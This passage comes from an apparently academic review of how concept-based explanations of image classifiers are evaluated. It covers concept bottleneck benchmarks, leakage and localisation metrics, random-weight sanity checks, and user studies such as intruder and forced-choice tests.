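Here H(C | U) is the uncertainty that remains about the concept when the unit's answer is known, and H(U | C) is the reverse. Identical answers give a VI of 0. The agreement score is 1 / (1 + VI). Purity is the best unit's agreement score minus the second-best unit's, averaged over all concepts.

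The purity formula uses the best-matching unit regardless of its name, so swapping the names "curved beak" and "red wing" leaves purity unchanged. The maximum purity also depends on how common the concepts are. Suppose two concepts are independent and each has a perfect unit. If each appears in half of the pictures, the VI between one concept and the other's unit is 2 bits, the agreement is 1/3, and the gap is 0.67. If each appears in only 2.5 per cent of pictures, there is little uncertainty about whether a picture contains either one, and the gap is only about 0.25. We may therefore learn little about the model from low purity on a dataset of rare parts.

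Concept-to-label leakage (CTL) measures whether a concept score reveals more about the class than the human label does. If u is the unit's score, c the label and y the true class, then

CTL = max(0, I(u, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

where I(u, y) is the amount by which knowing u reduces the uncertainty H(y) about the class. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is about 7.6 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so a unit that gives such answers can leak at most 0.13. A graded score has no such limit, because a beak score of 0.81 might be typical of one species and 0.84 of another.

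Leakage isn't always a fault, since a graded score may simply measure how red the wing is. The formula can't distinguish information about the wing's redness from information about the background.

### High concept accuracy, weak localisation

The supervised half of CBM-Bench applies these scores to six models that all use a ResNet-50 image network. Three are "soft", meaning that the final classifier receives graded values: the original CBM; a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by 16 numbers; and a "minimal" CBM, which adds noise to its concept values during training. In the other three, which are "hard", the classifier receives yes-or-no values. These are an autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of a stochastic CBM, which models how concepts vary together.

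Alshami and colleagues trained each model three times on each of three datasets: CUB, PartImageNet and a subset of Pascal-Part. The Pascal-Part subset has 4,737 single-object pictures, covering 20 classes and 89 parts. The table gives the range over the six models, with EPG calculated from three kinds of heat map.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | EPG, Grad-CAM | EPG, Guided Grad-CAM | EPG, Input×Gradient |
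|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95–96% (minimal CBM: 72%) | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 98–99% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% (minimal CBM: 77%) | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

Nearly all the models predict the concepts accurately, yet most of the heat in their heatmaps usually falls outside the annotated region. The minimal CBM has by far the lowest concept accuracy on CUB and Pascal-Part but the highest class accuracy on both (74 and 83 per cent). Its lead in class accuracy is small, but it evidently did not come from good concept scores.

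The Pascal-Part figures are even weaker than they look. The mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for the 89 parts average about 5.4 per cent of the picture, so a heat map that covered everything evenly would have an EPG of about 5 per cent. The models score barely above or slightly below this by two of the three methods.

The higher figures for CUB may be partly due to larger masks. Alshami and colleagues list mask sizes by species for CUB and by part for the other datasets, which suggests that the CUB masks outline the whole bird. If so, an EPG of 40 per cent for "curved beak" would mean that most of the heat falls outside the bird.

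The table also shows how much EPG depends on the attribution method. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarse map. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel value by the score's sensitivity to that pixel, which gives a fine and often noisy map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a coarse map by a fine one, so heat remains only where both maps have it. On CUB, Guided Grad-CAM roughly doubles the EPG of the same models.

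The ranking of the models also changes with the attribution method. On CUB, the minimal CBM comes last with Grad-CAM and ties for first with Input×Gradient. The rank correlation between these two methods is −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part. Six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a difference of a few points in EPG clearly doesn't justify preferring one model. A low EPG can mean that the model relies on the wrong region or that the heat map misrepresents what the model relies on. All three methods give low values on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, so the finding that localisation is weak on these datasets is more reliable than any ranking.

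Aysel and colleagues got a similar result for post-hoc CBMs with a different kind of location test. They had no masks, so they used the centre points that CUB provides for 12 body parts, and matched 89 of the 112 concepts to these points. They then checked whether the hottest part of each concept's heat map contained the matching point. For the most important concept in each picture, the hottest twelfth of the picture contained the point 13 per cent of the time, the hottest quarter 33 per cent, and the hottest half 59 per cent. Randomly placed regions of the same sizes would contain it 8, 25 and 50 per cent of the time. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle, so a fixed central region might do as well as the heat maps.

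The hard models have higher purity than the soft models on all three datasets and almost no leakage, while the soft models leak most on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Part of the hard models' advantage comes from the limit of one bit per answer. CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it would miss species information spread over a combination of answers.

Alshami and colleagues add CTL, 1 − EPG and 1 − purity to get an "intervention risk", a rough measure of how unreliable it would be to correct a model's concepts by hand. Purity has a ceiling below 1, so the sum can't reach zero even for a flawless model. The sum also depends on the attribution method. They present it as a heuristic that doesn't replace the separate scores.

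### Looking up the species

CUB gives every image of a species the same concept labels, so a model can reach perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and outputting its 112 labels, without detecting any of the concepts.

A model that infers concepts from the species can score well even if it often gets the species wrong. Suppose it names the right species in 73 per cent of photographs and otherwise picks a similar species that shares 85 per cent (an invented figure) of the concept labels. Its concept accuracy is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.85 ≈ 0.96, about what CBM-Bench measured. A score of 96 per cent is therefore no evidence against the models working this way, though the calculation doesn't prove that they do.

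Saralajew and colleagues compared the 112 yes-or-no answers of a concept embedding model with the complete list for each of the 200 species. On average, the closest list differed from the model's answers in only 3.9 entries, although many photographs don't show all the parts.

Most of the scores in this section can't detect a perfect look-up. Its answers are identical to the labels, so its accuracy, IoU and correlation are all 1. Its leakage is 0 because its answers contain exactly as much information about the species as the labels do, and its purity equals that of the labels. Of these scores, only EPG could detect the problem, and it would need masks for individual parts.

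An explanation is circular if the model looks up a bird's concepts from its species. The model recognises an ibis and infers that it must have a curved beak, and the curved beak is then given as the reason for the label "ibis". A user who corrects the beak score would also be changing a representation of the species inside the model.

### Small patches and blurred parts

Saralajew and colleagues restricted what each concept score could depend on, to find out how much of the species information in the scores comes from outside the relevant part. For each concept, their model computes a score at every position in the picture and keeps the highest. They trained the model on species-level concept labels alone, froze it, and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the 112 scores. The classifier's accuracy shows how much information about the species the scores contain.

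The classifier reached 72 per cent accuracy with a ResNet-50, where the features at each position can draw on most of the picture. The researchers then substituted BagNets, in which each position depends only on a small square of the 224-pixel-wide picture. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, 32 per cent with 17 by 17, and 16 per cent with 9 by 9. The 43 per cent is close to the 37.5 per cent that classifiers achieved with the crowd workers' answers.

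Some of the drop from 72 to 43 per cent has a cause other than improper evidence. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8 per cent with ResNet-50 to 90.4 per cent with the largest squares, and a small square may not show enough of a wing to judge its shape. Changing the network may also alter more than the size of the region. For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the drop as an exact measure of improper evidence. Another of their comparisons uses the same network throughout. When they trained the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43 to 55 per cent, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent.

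Small patches also make it possible to trace each score to the square that produced it, without a heat map. Under species-level labels, that square was centred within about 34 pixels of the right body part for 80 per cent of head and bill concepts, but only 18 per cent of body concepts, 21 per cent of wing concepts and 1 per cent of tail concepts. The model often used the head, which is a good guide to the species, as evidence for the rest of the bird. After training on the per-image labels, the share fell to 59 per cent for the head and rose to 46 per cent for the body and 39 per cent for the wings. Tails and legs remained below 10 per cent.

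In a further experiment, they blurred the body part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept score fell. For the small-patch model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.44, which was 0.36 more than when they blurred a random place. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

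In a concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, blurring the part relevant to a concept lowered the concept's score by only 0.03. The drop was 0.02 larger than for a random blur and 0.003 larger than for blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases.

The two models' drops aren't comparable, because the scales and the networks differ. Probabilities near 1 also change very little when the raw score changes. If the raw score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. This could hide a real reaction to blurring, but it doesn't easily explain why blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect as blurring the right one.

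### Agreement and use

A high IoU or correlation on per-image labels supports the claim that a unit agrees with what annotators call "curved beak", at least in pictures like the labelled ones. An EPG that is high relative to the size of the mask suggests that the evidence also comes from the right place. None of these scores supports the claim that the model's decision uses the concept, because their formulas don't include the model's class prediction. The leakage formula uses the true class instead. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same distinction by limiting their framework to the step from input to activation and excluding the step from activation to output.

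The concept embedding model can predict concepts accurately even though the concept scores a user would inspect lack some of the information behind its decisions. In experiments by Saralajew and colleagues, its concept accuracy on species-level labels was 95 per cent, and it named the right species 77 per cent of the time. A linear classifier given only its concept scores reached 70 per cent, while one given its internal lists of numbers reached 75 per cent. The gap was wider with per-image labels, where the model reached 68 per cent, the classifier using concept scores 52 per cent, and the classifier using the internal lists 69 per cent.

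Aysel and colleagues tried to include concept importance in an annotation-based score. For each test picture, they ranked the concepts of a post-hoc CBM by their contribution to the decision (weight times concept score) and checked whether the top concept was among the picture's labels. It was in only 49 per cent of pictures, compared with 84 per cent when they ranked by concept score alone. The concept that contributes most to the decision is therefore often absent from the picture, even though the one the model detects most strongly is usually present.

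The test marks some good reasons as errors, because the absence of a concept can be a good reason for a prediction. If "white throat" has a negative score and a negative weight for a species with a black throat, the product is positive, so the lack of a white throat counts in favour of that species.

They also computed the cosine similarity between each concept's weights across the 200 species and the annotations, which was −0.63 for "black eye". This value can change even when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same amount to every species' "black eye" weight shifts all the species' scores equally, so the predictions stay the same, but it changes the cosine similarity. A large enough addition would make the similarity positive.

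## What can looking at example images and heat maps show?

Correlation, IoU and EPG all need annotated images. Researchers who have none usually look at examples instead. They run a set of images through the network and keep the few that activate a unit most strongly. They then overlay an attribution map on each image, decide what the highlighted regions have in common, and name the unit after that. They show a few of the results in a figure in the paper.

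*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) contains a typical display. For each picture, it shows a bar chart of concepts, with a Grad-CAM heat map for each concept and four example pictures below. A photograph of a viaduct activates two concepts, which the researchers describe as architecture and sky. Another picture activates concepts they describe as reptiles, aquatic animals and trucks, and they treat the last one as a mistake by the model. Four example pictures of trucks would be consistent with that explanation, but also with a unit that responds to something this picture shares with trucks, in which case the concept's name is wrong.

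### How often looking is the only check

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable, while 58 per cent included a quantitative evaluation and 22 per cent a user study. The share that relied on examples alone fell over the period. However, 73 of the papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one property, often plausibility.

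*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) examines 512 journal articles published between January 2021 and February 2024. More than 58 per cent of them did not evaluate their explanations, 20 per cent relied on anecdotal evidence, about 8 per cent asked domain experts, and about 19 per cent used a quantitative measure. These articles apply explanation methods to practical problems, while Nauta and colleagues counted papers that introduce such methods, so the figures don't show that standards fell after 2020.

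The closest match to the 2022 review is a count in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31 per cent. According to the model's answers, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. They did not count the papers that rely on examples alone, so these figures don't show whether a third of papers still do.

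Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Usually, the person who judges the examples also wrote the paper. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports human evaluations in only 128 of 18,254 papers. The true number is probably higher, because the search found explicit mentions of human studies or similar terms in just 253 papers, and only those could count. But even the 11 per cent that Moshkovitz and colleagues found leaves a large majority of papers without an outside viewer.

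### What inspection is good for

Looking at examples is a good way to find out what to test. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, the heat maps for one picture highlight tyres and a white background, and those for another highlight a cat's face and a black background. A list of concepts written in advance might well have left out the backgrounds. After seeing them, a researcher can test whether changing the background changes the class score.

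Examples can also explain a puzzling score. Alshami and colleagues found that the regions their supervised models highlighted for a concept were somewhat similar across pictures, even though little of the heat fell on the annotated part. The example heat maps suggested that the models may attend to the whole object or to a large area around the part. Example patches also gave the researchers reason to distrust one of their benchmark's scores, because it rated concepts as mixtures of meanings when the patches looked alike.

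By inspecting images, people can also find concepts outside the annotators' vocabulary, such as the ship masts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found. Gross failures are also easy to see. If the strongest examples of a unit called "curved beak" include a lorry and a bowl of soup, the name is wrong or the unit has no simple name.

A few pictures are enough for all these purposes because each requires showing only that something exists, such as a feature the vocabulary lacks or a case the name doesn't fit. A concept's name is a general claim about which pictures activate the unit and which don't, so a few examples that fit the name can't establish it, although examples that don't fit can refute it.

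Inspection can't show whether the model's decision uses the concept, and neither can the annotation-based scores. The example images and heat map for a concept score would be the same whatever the later layers did with that score.

### The "pets" unit

Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures to show why strongly activating examples can't confirm a unit's name. The pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for only the first three, so the right name is "pet".

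They compare four names using recall, precision and IoU. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the name. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the name that activate the unit. (Many researchers use these two words the other way round.)

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
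| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score, and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU gives its highest score to "pet" alone.

Judging a name by the unit's strongest examples amounts to measuring recall. Let aᵢ be 1 if picture i is among the pictures that activate the unit strongly, and 0 otherwise. Let cᵢ be 1 if a viewer would say that picture i fits the name, and 0 otherwise. The viewer sees only the pictures with aᵢ = 1, so the share that fits is

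Σ aᵢcᵢ / Σ aᵢ

which is the definition of recall. Pictures with aᵢ = 0 add nothing to either sum. This makes the method cheap, since nobody has to look at the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, but those are the pictures that distinguish "pet" from "animal".

Replacing a name with a broader one can change some of the cᵢ from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so recall can't fall. The name "thing" would give every unit perfect recall. People usually choose more sensible names, but even a plausible name can be far too broad. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 bird photographs show a red wing and that a unit is active only in 20 of those 500, all of birds in flight. Every example fits the name "red wing", so recall is 1. But the unit is inactive in the other 480, so precision and IoU are both 0.04.

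The top few examples may not show that a unit's name is too narrow, but recall over all the activating pictures would. Suppose a unit is active in 200 pictures, with the 50 strongest activations coming from red wings and the other 150 from red berries. The top nine pictures all show wings, so the name "red wing" has a recall of 1 on those nine but 0.25 on all 200. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

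When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on units whose concept is known, recall did worse than even plain accuracy, averaging 0.67 against 0.72.

### Selection and expectation

Researchers choose which concepts to show in a paper. If a method finds 1,000 concepts and a figure has room for six, the figure can look equally good whether 50 of the concepts have clear examples or 950 do. *Unifying VXAI* warns that inspection is prone to this kind of cherry-picking.

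A similar problem occurs in statistics. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) produces the same kind of result with BERT, a language network, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The experiment passes 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, extracts the main directions of variation in each layer, and correlates each direction with whether the sentence is positive or negative. Several correlations are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although a network with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment.

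About five of every 100 such tests would pass that threshold by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove these results, but the experiment deliberately omits it. Readers can't apply a similar correction to a figure of six attractive concepts unless the author reports how many others there were and how they looked.

Expectations also affect how people read each picture. Someone who has just named a unit "curved beak" is likely to accept a warm patch anywhere near the head as a match. *Unifying VXAI* notes that people who evaluate their own systems are especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already believes. Having colleagues review the figures doesn't remove the problem if they read the captions first, because they then have the same expectation.

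### Heat maps that look right

*Unifying VXAI* describes four situations that a viewer can't tell apart by looking at a heat map. A sensible-looking map can come from a sound model and a correct map, or from a flawed model and an incorrect map whose errors happen to cancel out. A strange-looking map can come from a flawed model and a correct map, or from a sound model and an incorrect map.

In the scarlet ibis example, if the heat lies on the mudflat, the model may be relying on the mudflat, or the heat map may be wrong. If the heat lies on the bird, the model may be relying on the bird, or it may be relying on the mudflat while the attribution method highlights the bird for some other reason, such as its sharp outline against a smooth background. A person who trusts sensible-looking maps reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four situations.

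The worry about outlines comes from an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether its heat maps changed. A heat map that describes what the network has learned should look very different after this change, but some maps still looked plausible. As Nauta and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues also showed that heat maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using anything from the network. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may therefore think that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

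A method that fails this test is unsuitable for explaining what the network learned. A method can pass the test and still produce wrong maps, because the test checks only whether the maps change when the weights change. Nauta and colleagues recommend repeating the randomisation several times, in case two maps are similar by chance.

The choice of attribution method also affects what a viewer sees. The CUB models that Alshami and colleagues tested look much better grounded with Guided Grad-CAM than with Grad-CAM, and a reader who sees only one set of maps cannot know this.

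Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by building the network from layers whose combined effect on a given picture is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The pixels' contributions then add up exactly to the concept's activation, so the heat map can show them without approximation. A person still has to decide what the highlighted pixels have in common, and may name the concept incorrectly even when the heat map is accurate.

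Some researchers show synthetic pictures, called feature visualisations, in place of real ones. A program adjusts each image pixel by pixel until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) demonstrates that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show arbitrary images without changing how the network responds to natural pictures. This works because the synthetic images activate units far more strongly than natural pictures do, so the network can behave differently on the two.

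Few people who train a network have a reason to tamper with it, but the result also matters for networks that haven't been tampered with. It shows that a unit's response to extreme synthetic images may not help much in predicting its response to ordinary photographs.

Real pictures are harder to manipulate, but it is still possible. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports that tampering can substantially change which nine test pictures activate a unit most strongly. A broader sample of strongly activating pictures often reveals the original concept.

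### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the test with random weights from heat maps to concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models and of versions of these models with random weights. They then used an automatic procedure to describe the features, much as a person would look at examples and choose a name, and to score the descriptions. In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

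*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar reports for other methods, including classifiers trained on activations and searches for the parts of a network that cause a behaviour. In some of the harder cases, the effect is much larger than expected by chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help in those cases, because the effect is real but misinterpreted.

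The likely reason is that a random network still passes on much of the information in its input. Two photographs full of red will usually produce similar activations even if the weights are random, so the strongest examples for some unit may all be red. "Red" may even be a correct name for that unit, but the examples would reflect a similarity among the pictures that existed before training, so they would not be evidence that the network had learned the concept.

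Not every method finds convincing features in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies one search procedure to three language models and to randomly weighted copies of them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random copies between 0.60 and 0.68. An open-ended search found no features in two of the random copies and one in the third. That feature responded to words such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", and could be rejected at a glance.

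These results don't contradict those of Heap and colleagues, since the methods and scores differ. But they mean that a reassuring result for one method can't replace testing another. The 2026 experiment used a single random seed, so it provides little evidence of how much the outcome varies between sets of random weights.

### Rules for looking

Most of these problems have remedies that need no concept labels, although they do need more looking.

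Researchers can avoid selective display by drawing concepts at random and showing every one they draw. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues illustrate their consistency measure this way, with randomly sampled concepts that have high scores and others that have low scores. Random draws, unlike hand-picked concepts, also support an estimate for the whole dictionary, though a small sample gives a wide range. If 12 of 20 randomly drawn concepts have clear examples, then between about 36 and 81 per cent of all the concepts probably do.

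The pictures should come from all levels of activation, including the weak ones, which would have revealed the red berries in the earlier example. Checking a name also takes more pictures than most figures contain. If nine randomly drawn activating pictures all fit the name, as many as 28 per cent of all activating pictures might still not fit, because nine draws would miss a share that large about one time in twenty. If thirty pictures all fit, this limit falls to about 10 per cent.

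When the sample includes a fixed number of pictures from each activation level, the results need to be weighted by how many pictures each level contains. For example, a unit might be strongly active in 100 pictures and weakly active in 900. If a viewer looks at ten of each, and all ten strong examples but only four weak ones fit the name, pooling them gives 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. Weighting gives (100 × 1 + 900 × 0.4) / 1,000, or 46 per cent.

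None of this detects a name that is too broad. To detect one, a viewer has to look for near misses, which are pictures where the concept is present but the unit does not activate. These are hard to find by random sampling when the concept is rare. If one photograph in 100 shows a curved beak, a viewer needs to look through about 2,000 photographs to see 20 curved beaks. At 1.5 seconds each, that takes 50 minutes for one concept, and noting which birds have curved beaks is a form of concept annotation.

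Class labels can shorten the search, because a classifier's test pictures usually have them already. Ibises, curlews and sunbirds all have curved beaks, so a viewer can sort the photographs of these species by activation and look at the lowest ones first. If the beak is clearly visible but the unit does not activate, the name is too broad. Using several species matters because a unit that responds to ibises in general would pass a test on ibises alone. The viewer can also look at the strongest activations among species with straight beaks, to check whether the unit responds when there is no curved beak.

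A control with random weights shows how good the examples would look if the network had learned nothing. The researcher gives a network of the same design random weights and runs the whole procedure again, including the naming. The researcher then compares the two sets of examples, ideally without knowing which is which. Several sets of random weights are better than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests other comparisons, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a copy from partway through training. These can help show which part of the network, or which stage of its training, a concept depends on.

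Finally, the viewer can write down a prediction before looking. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which Nauta and colleagues quote, asks for "clear, specific, testable and falsifiable hypotheses" about explanations. Psychologists adopted preregistration, a formal version of this practice, after many of their published results turned out to be false positives. For the "red wing" unit, the prediction might be that it is active for red wings whether the bird is flying or perched, and inactive for red berries and red bellies. As Oikarinen and colleagues advise, the test pictures should differ from those that suggested the name, since a name will fit the pictures it came from.

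A written prediction also changes what counts as a failure. If the researchers who described a concept as "trucks" had first written that it would be active only for trucks, its activation on the picture with reptiles and aquatic animals would have counted against the name. They could still have argued that the model had made an error, but they would have needed more evidence, such as new truck pictures on which the concept is reliably active. When several people make such predictions without seeing the activations, and somebody counts how often they are right, inspection becomes a controlled user study.

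## Can human viewing be turned into a measurement without labelling every image?

A count of correct predictions means little unless we know how many people would get right by guessing. A test therefore needs a fixed question with a right answer, so that guessing has a known success rate, and enough trials to tell skill from luck. It also needs a control condition in which people answer the same question without the information being tested.

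None of this requires concept annotations, because the right answers come from the network. A unit's activations show which of two pictures it responds to more strongly, and the network's output shows which class it predicts. People look only at the few pictures in their own trials.

### Fifteen right out of twenty

Suppose a woman sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit. She then sees two new pictures and has to say which of them also activates it. After 20 such choices she has 15 right. A guesser has an even chance each time, so the probability of 15 or more right answers is the number of ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right, divided by the number of possible outcomes:

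(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

Someone guessing would do this well about one time in 48, so she was probably not guessing. Her true success rate is still unclear, because anything from about 51 to 91 per cent is compatible with the result.

If all 20 choices concerned one unit, the result applies only to that unit. If each concerned a different unit, the result describes the average unit, and some units may be incomprehensible. Neither result is enough to name a unit, because the viewer may have matched the pictures by a shade of red while thinking of wings.

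### Finding the intruder

In an intruder test, people see several pictures that express one concept and one that does not, and try to find the odd one out. Fel, Picard and colleagues ran such a test in *CRAFT* (2022), which introduced a method that finds concepts by applying matrix factorisation to the activations of image crops. Each trial had five crops from pictures of the same class, four from one concept and one from another, so guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The 73 participants were unpaid volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. Each did 30 trials, half with concepts and half with "sub-concepts", which the method finds by taking the crops that express a concept most strongly and factorising their activations at an earlier layer.

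The laypeople found the intruder in 61 per cent of the concept trials and 67 per cent of the sub-concept trials, and the experts in 70 and 75 per cent. All four are far above the chance level of 20 per cent, so the crops of a concept usually share something that people can see. The evidence that sub-concepts are clearer is weaker, because the difference was barely significant for laypeople (p = 0.043) and not significant for experts (p = 0.18).

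Fel and colleagues also showed participants a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group it fitted better. Participants chose the sub-concept about 75 per cent of the time. This is somewhat expected, since a crop usually resembles its closest neighbours more than the larger group around them.

An intruder test is harder when the intruder comes from the same class. Almost any unit would pass if the intruder were a lorry among four beaks. The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the number of options. *CRAFT* used five, while *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) gave its 42 participants four pieces of text, which raises the guessing rate from 20 to 25 per cent. Raw percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

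Comparing two methods within one study is safer. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* reports a study in which 72 people each answered 18 questions about concepts from its own model and from an older one, BotCL. Accuracy was up to 25 per cent higher with the new model's concepts when people looked for an intruder, and up to 64 per cent higher when they chose a picture to complete a set. These are the largest differences, so the typical gain is smaller.

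### Choosing between two pictures

The worked example uses a forced-choice test, in which people predict a unit's response to pictures they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave ten people such choices about units in the image network Inception V1. The reference images were sometimes photographs and sometimes synthetic feature visualisations, and a control condition had no reference images.

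People chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs, 82 per cent with synthetic pictures and close to 50 per cent with no reference images. In a second experiment, 23 people saw a single reference image and chose correctly 73 per cent of the time when it was a photograph and 65 per cent when it was synthetic. Experts did no better than laypeople. People did only slightly better on hand-picked units than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant, so the good results don't depend on selecting attractive examples.

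Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance people could achieve. As *Don't trust your eyes* points out, each choice paired a picture that activated the unit extremely strongly with one that activated it extremely weakly. Telling two moderately activating pictures apart may be much harder, so 92 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how well people understand the unit.

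Another weakness of forced choice is that many versions also show the pictures that activate a unit least, which participants can use to eliminate an answer. If the least activating pictures mostly show corn and one of the two new pictures shows corn, the other is probably right, whatever the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect for two networks that an earlier study had compared. They replaced each unit's strongest pictures with ones from the middle of its ranking, which give almost no information about the unit, and left the rest of the task unchanged.

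Accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). The earlier study had found ResNet-50 more interpretable, with 83 per cent accuracy against 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Those scores are about 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 27 points above it for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. The no-reference control in the 2020 experiment could not have revealed the problem, because it also removed the least activating pictures.

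The same correction weakens the worked example. If people who know nothing about the unit can get 60 per cent right by elimination, the probability that they get at least 15 out of 20 right rises from 2 to about 13 per cent.

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a clicking task, which has no wrong option to eliminate. People study a feature's strongest pictures and heat maps, then click where they think the feature is active in a new picture. Clicking a spot of average heat scores 50, and clicking the hottest spot scores 100. In a separate task, people write a description. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses on at least 500 features from each of six models. Most features received only a few trials because, in a pilot, testing more features improved the estimate for a model more than repeating trials on the same ones.

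The median click score was 86 for a model trained on labelled pictures and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models. Random clicks score lower when a feature's heat is concentrated in a small area, because most of the picture is then colder than average, so they would not average exactly 50. This favours diffuse features, yet the models with concentrated heat did best. The scoring also assumes the attribution map is correct, though a second attribution method gave broadly the same order of models.

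People can also be asked to locate a concept by choosing from a fixed set of answers. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, asked 120 people which of four marked regions in a new picture matched a concept. Participants chose correctly 69 per cent of the time for concepts from DisParQ, which assigns each part of a picture to one concept, and 60 and 53 per cent of the time for concepts from two other methods. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

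### Asking for a rating

The user study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had a control condition, but its questions had no right answers. The researchers drew 100 early-layer and 100 late-layer concepts at random from their network and added 60 single channels from a comparable network as a baseline. For each concept or channel, participants saw the ten images that activated it most strongly and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. Every channel came with heat maps, while each concept came in two versions, with and without them, which made 460 questions. The researchers divided these among ten groups so that nobody saw both versions of the same concept.

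The 38 volunteers rated the concepts far above the channels in both early and late layers. Their rankings of the late-layer concepts partly agreed with the C²-score, an automatic measure of how much a concept's image regions resemble one another. Heat maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The increase was 3 points for a concept that responds to plain backgrounds and 2.5 for one that responds to upward curves.

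With 38 people in ten groups, only about four people rated each version of a concept, so the largest rises are partly luck. The published comparison of the two versions also covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or lower without heat maps. Some of those concepts scored low because they happened to get strict raters, and a different group would tend to rate them higher even if the heat maps had no effect. Part of the half-point gain may come from this selection. Comparing all 200 concepts would avoid the problem.

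Ratings also measure how clear a concept seems, which is closer to plausibility than to understanding. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants described features and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though that model had the lowest click score and their descriptions of its features agreed with one another least.

### Predicting the network's answer

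Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. If S(x) is the person's prediction for input x and f(x) is the model's answer, the score is the share of test inputs for which S(x) = f(x). The score does not depend on the input's true class, so when the model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the correct prediction is "wolf".

Fel and colleagues tested 1,150 online participants using a procedure from an earlier benchmark. Participants studied pictures with the model's predictions and an explanation, and tried to infer the rules behind the predictions. They then predicted the model's answers for new pictures without seeing explanations, since an explanation could give away the answer. A baseline group went through the same steps but never saw an explanation.

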